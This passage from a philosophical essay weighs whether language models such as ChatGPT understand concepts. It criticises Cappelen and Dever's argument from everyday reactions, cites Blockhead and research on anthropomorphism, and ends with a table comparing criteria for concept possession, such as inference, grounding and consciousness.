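Banning words doesn't assume either answer, but the remaining words can hide an assumption. The critic and defender may both still say that the internal state is "about" lemons but mean different things. They can ban "about" too, but if they keep banning words, they may no longer be able to ask a real question. Some philosophers think that knowledge is a natural kind, like gold, and that a list of abilities could leave out what makes something knowledge, just as "yellow, heavy, malleable" leaves out what makes something gold. Those philosophers would have to say what the list leaves out and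 why it matters.

### Looking and seeing

Cappelen and Dever reject the idea of starting with criteria. A biologist doesn't need a theory of what makes something a frog before she can find frogs, and to find out whether Nora speaks Mandarin, we ask some Mandarin speakers to talk to her. They say we should treat ChatGPT the same way. We ask it for the capital of France, and observe that it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that anything which reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, that anything which knows things has beliefs, and so on, until they conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

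They also argue that people mean such descriptions literally. Someone who says her fridge is angry with her will take it back if challenged, but someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will stand by it. This test seems too easy to pass, since a traveller who says the timetable told her when the train left may stand by that too, without thinking that timetables have minds.

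Cappelen and Dever consider the charge that they beg the question. They agree that evidence can be too close to the conclusion. For example, a prosecutor can't offer "Jones murdered Smith" as evidence that Jones is guilty of murder. But they say that no starting point would convince every sceptic, and that they start from a reaction most people share if they have no theory to defend.

But the reliability of this reaction is part of the dispute. People learned to recognise understanding by dealing with other people and animals. A language model could produce the usual signs of understanding just because it was trained on human writing, as it could with descriptions of sourness. Blockhead would produce all of these signs and would also reliably answer questions on every topic. Cappelen and Dever accept that observations can be wrong and that mental states can have mimics, so they could make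 an exception for Blockhead once they learned how it worked, but they would then be conceding that facts about the inside of a system matter.

The reaction may be widespread without being reliable. Cappelen and Dever cite research by Myra Cheng and others which found that scientific papers increasingly describe language models in human-like terms, and they treat this as evidence that the descriptions are right. Ibrahim and Cheng report the same trend but regard anthropomorphism as an automatic response that even experts have, and they want researchers to question it.

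Cappelen and Dever assume that our ordinary way of detecting understanding works on language models until someone shows that it doesn't, which is not quite the same as assuming their conclusion. This assumption may be reasonable for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot for a recipe, but it gives a sceptic little reason to change her mind.

### Which criteria have independent support?

A criterion that nobody can check doesn't necessarily beg the question. The argument for requiring consciousness may be weak, but it isn't simply that people are conscious. Support and checking are therefore separate in the table.

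| Criterion | What supports it, apart from the human case? | Can researchers check it in a network? | Do people pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of properties | Any thinker without the information will confuse lemons with other things | Yes, although a network may reasonably weight properties differently from people | Mostly, but they differ over details and no single property seems essential |
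| Inference | Information is of little use unless it leads to the right conclusions in new cases | Yes, with unfamiliar questions and by changing internal states | For everyday conclusions, but many can't explain how ordinary things work |
| Connection to the thing | Without it, nothing makes a thought true or false of lemons in particular | Partly, by studying its training and internal states, but philosophers disagree about what connection is enough | Yes, often by relying on other people |
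| Perception and action | Any thinker needs them to find and use a lemon, but perhaps not to answer questions about one | Yes, in multimodal models and robots | Most do, but some patients who fail can still explain what a lemon is |
| Consciousness | A disputed argument that only experience gives thoughts their own meaning, and a stronger case that knowing how lemons taste requires it | No, because there is no agreed test | Presumably, though people also use concepts unconsciously |
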